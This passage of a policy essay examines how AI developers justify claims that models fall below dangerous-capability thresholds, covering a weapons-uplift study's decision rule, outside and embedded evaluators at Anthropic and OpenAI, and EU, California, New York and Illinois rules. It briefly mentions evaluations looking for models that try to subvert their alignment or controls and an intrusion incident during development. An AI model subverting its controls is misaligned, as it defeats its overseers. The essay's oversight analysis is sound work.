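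This is the clearest published example of a developer turning a vague phrase into a rule and then applying it. Using instruction quality alone would have flagged all four domains, and using uplift alone would have flagged one. The researchers had decided beforehand how to combine the criteria, so they couldn't choose between these readings after seeing the data.

The rule is lenient because a model that misses a single criterion stays below the threshold, however far it exceeds the rest. The 10% requirement also works badly for rare events, since a model that raised the chance of success from 2% to 8% would quadruple it and still fall short. For the biological plans made with the model, the lowest of the experts' average estimates of successfully delivering the weapon was 7%. On that measure, the model couldn't have met the requirement even if people without it had no chance of success. It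 could still have met the requirement on other measures, such as the accuracy of the plans.

The statistical test, like any plain cut-off, is also more likely to clear a model when the study is small or noisy. With about 45 people in each group, it could easily miss moderate uplift. The same data would support a verdict much better if the researchers tested whether they could rule out a 10% improvement.

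The study's question also differs slightly from the one in the developers' frameworks. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is a completed degree in science or engineering, but the biological part of this study would exclude a biology graduate. OpenAI's thresholds concern thousands of deaths, while the study uses 100 casualties. Nobody carried out the plans, so the estimates of success are the experts' guesses. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and expect developers to recalibrate the cut-offs as models improve.

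### Reviewing the reasoning

An outside tester gives a model tasks and reports what happened. An outside reviewer reads the developer's evidence and asks whether the conclusion follows, as METR did with Anthropic's AI research verdicts. More outside testing won't necessarily supply the missing assumptions, because testers leave them out too. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, scored 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems, some by developers and some by outside groups. Eighteen discussed their limitations at least briefly, but only 12 mentioned their assumptions, and none did so thoroughly. Two of the three METR reports in the sample scored zero on assumptions. (STREAM, the reporting checklist for chemical and biological tests, asks for some of the same information.)

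Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report if the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version leaves out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusion. The reviewer receives the report with only the redactions needed for legal reasons, and Anthropic asks for published comments within 30 days. The comments must address whether the report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, which key claims the reviewer disputes and why, and how Anthropic could reduce the risk further. They must also cover the redactions, including whether anything hidden from the public matters to a disagreement.

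These are the right questions, but the rule for when to ask them has a gap. A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the AI research threshold. If Anthropic concludes that a model is below that threshold, it therefore doesn't need an outsider to check that conclusion, and no conclusion about weapons can trigger the requirement. So far Anthropic has sought reviews anyway, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand one. It would be better to require a review whenever Anthropic itself describes a conclusion as unclear or uncertain, which would have covered several of its conclusions in 2026.

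In September 2026, Anthropic promised to go further by letting independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why outsiders wanted this. Outside evaluators had usually tested a finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face intrusion arose much earlier in development, when no outsider was evaluating the model. Many risks also depend on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by testing the model.

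Anthropic started with METR in October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, has a lower tier of access that requires approval to publish, so it has less freedom than METR to disagree publicly with Anthropic's conclusions.

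OpenAI's programme is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest to a review of reasoning, describing a six-week project to judge the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these projects covers capability verdicts. A similar six-week review of OpenAI's five self-improvement tests could settle whether their cut-offs make sense.

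Researchers have complained about the terms. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of groups but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

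The terms bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction matters especially for verdicts, because a reviewer would hear an employee's doubts about a verdict in conversation and couldn't prove them any other way.

The independence of evaluators is another concern. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

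Reviewers can see evidence that readers can't, such as data on unreleased models and the private risk report that Anthropic showed METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it shares the evidence with evaluators who publish "reasoned conclusions". Readers then have to trust the reviewer instead of the company, which is an improvement if the reviewer is independent. Readers can judge the link between evidence and threshold for themselves only if the company publishes its assumptions, which it can do even when the results stay private.

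### What the law asks for

A law can require a developer to publish only its conclusion, or also the reasoning behind it. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, does the most to require the reasoning. Signing is voluntary, but the code gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

The Code's chapter on safety and security requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what models can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. Every assessment of a major risk under the Code therefore includes something like a finding that the model is below a threshold. On a plain reading, a developer whose model has reached its top tier, as Astra did with OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, has to add another above it. Signatories must also justify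 how their use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case tests don't draw out a model's full ability.

When a signatory releases a model, it gives the EU's AI Office a report justifying in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. The report must include the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are close to the falsification conditions that Reed and colleagues looked for but did not find in the model reports of 2025. For example, if a developer's conclusion about biological risk depended on novices lacking laboratory skill, the developer would have to write that a trial in which novices succeeded with the model's help would invalidate that conclusion.

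However, signatories send this reasoning to the AI Office. They only have to publish summaries, with sensitive details removed, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The public may therefore see little more than a developer's conclusion, even if the developer complies fully.

By contrast, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires publication but less argument. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that build the most advanced models must publish and follow a framework describing how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. A developer could apparently comply by naming its tests, giving the scores and stating that the model is below the threshold, without explaining why the scores support that conclusion.

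The law also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. A company that dropped a threshold after a model had passed it, as xAI did in 2025, would now have to justify the change publicly. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This could matter when a company states its conclusions more firmly in public than in private, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

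SB 53 also sets its own scale of harm, counting a risk as catastrophic if the model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's thresholds start at far greater harm, so a model could be well below them and still pose a catastrophic risk under California law. Deciding whether a model meets OpenAI's thresholds therefore can't replace the assessment California requires.

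New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, so it also focuses on published frameworks rather than the argument for each conclusion about whether a model crosses a threshold. It adds a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The office's staff might press developers for unpublished reasoning.

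Illinois has gone further than either state by requiring audits, which begin in 2028. Whether these audits examine a developer's reasoning depends on what auditors are asked to check. Anthropic already commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, which the policy limits to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor with the same brief would confirm that a developer ran its debugging test and compared the score with the preset figure, but wouldn't assess whether the figure was sensible. A developer could therefore pass a compliance audit by committing to little in its framework.

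Anthropic supported the Californian, New York and Illinois bills, but The Decoder reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, no longer considers transparency laws enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for dangers that include biological weapons and automated AI research, and an agency that can block a model. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that in November he called for a ban on training or releasing models that cross specified capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Under such a law, a model's legality would depend on whether it was judged to be below the threshold. If the statute copied a phrase like "significantly help", the agency would have to decide what it meant while facing companies with billions of dollars at stake in the decision.

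### Burden, secrecy and wishful arguments

Good evidence takes a lot of work. The weapons study by Gupta and colleagues produced about 700 plans, and four to six experts graded each one, which makes roughly 2,800 to 4,200 gradings for a single model. No developer could repeat this for every release. Writing down the assumptions takes far less work, and the table for Sol needed no new experiment. Much of an argument also carries over between models. Anthropic suggests in its policy that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, and that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

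Inability arguments are harder to publish than test scores. A good one names the step that the model can't help with, and publishing that step would show an attacker where to look for help elsewhere. A developer could instead publish the form of the argument and the strength of the evidence, and name the step only to a reviewer or regulator. Few arguments about AI research or staff surveys would need this protection.

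The most serious objection to safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had treated it largely as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. AI developers face stronger temptations, with a release date approaching and rivals close behind. A neat table of claims can also make a weak argument look rigorous.

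In its policy, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to share what it finds, which is a partial remedy. A developer could go further by having a separate team or an outside reviewer write the best argument that the model has crossed the threshold, and publishing it next to the official one. For Sol, that argument would have begun with the zero-days that Irregular reported and the three runs that ended two steps short.
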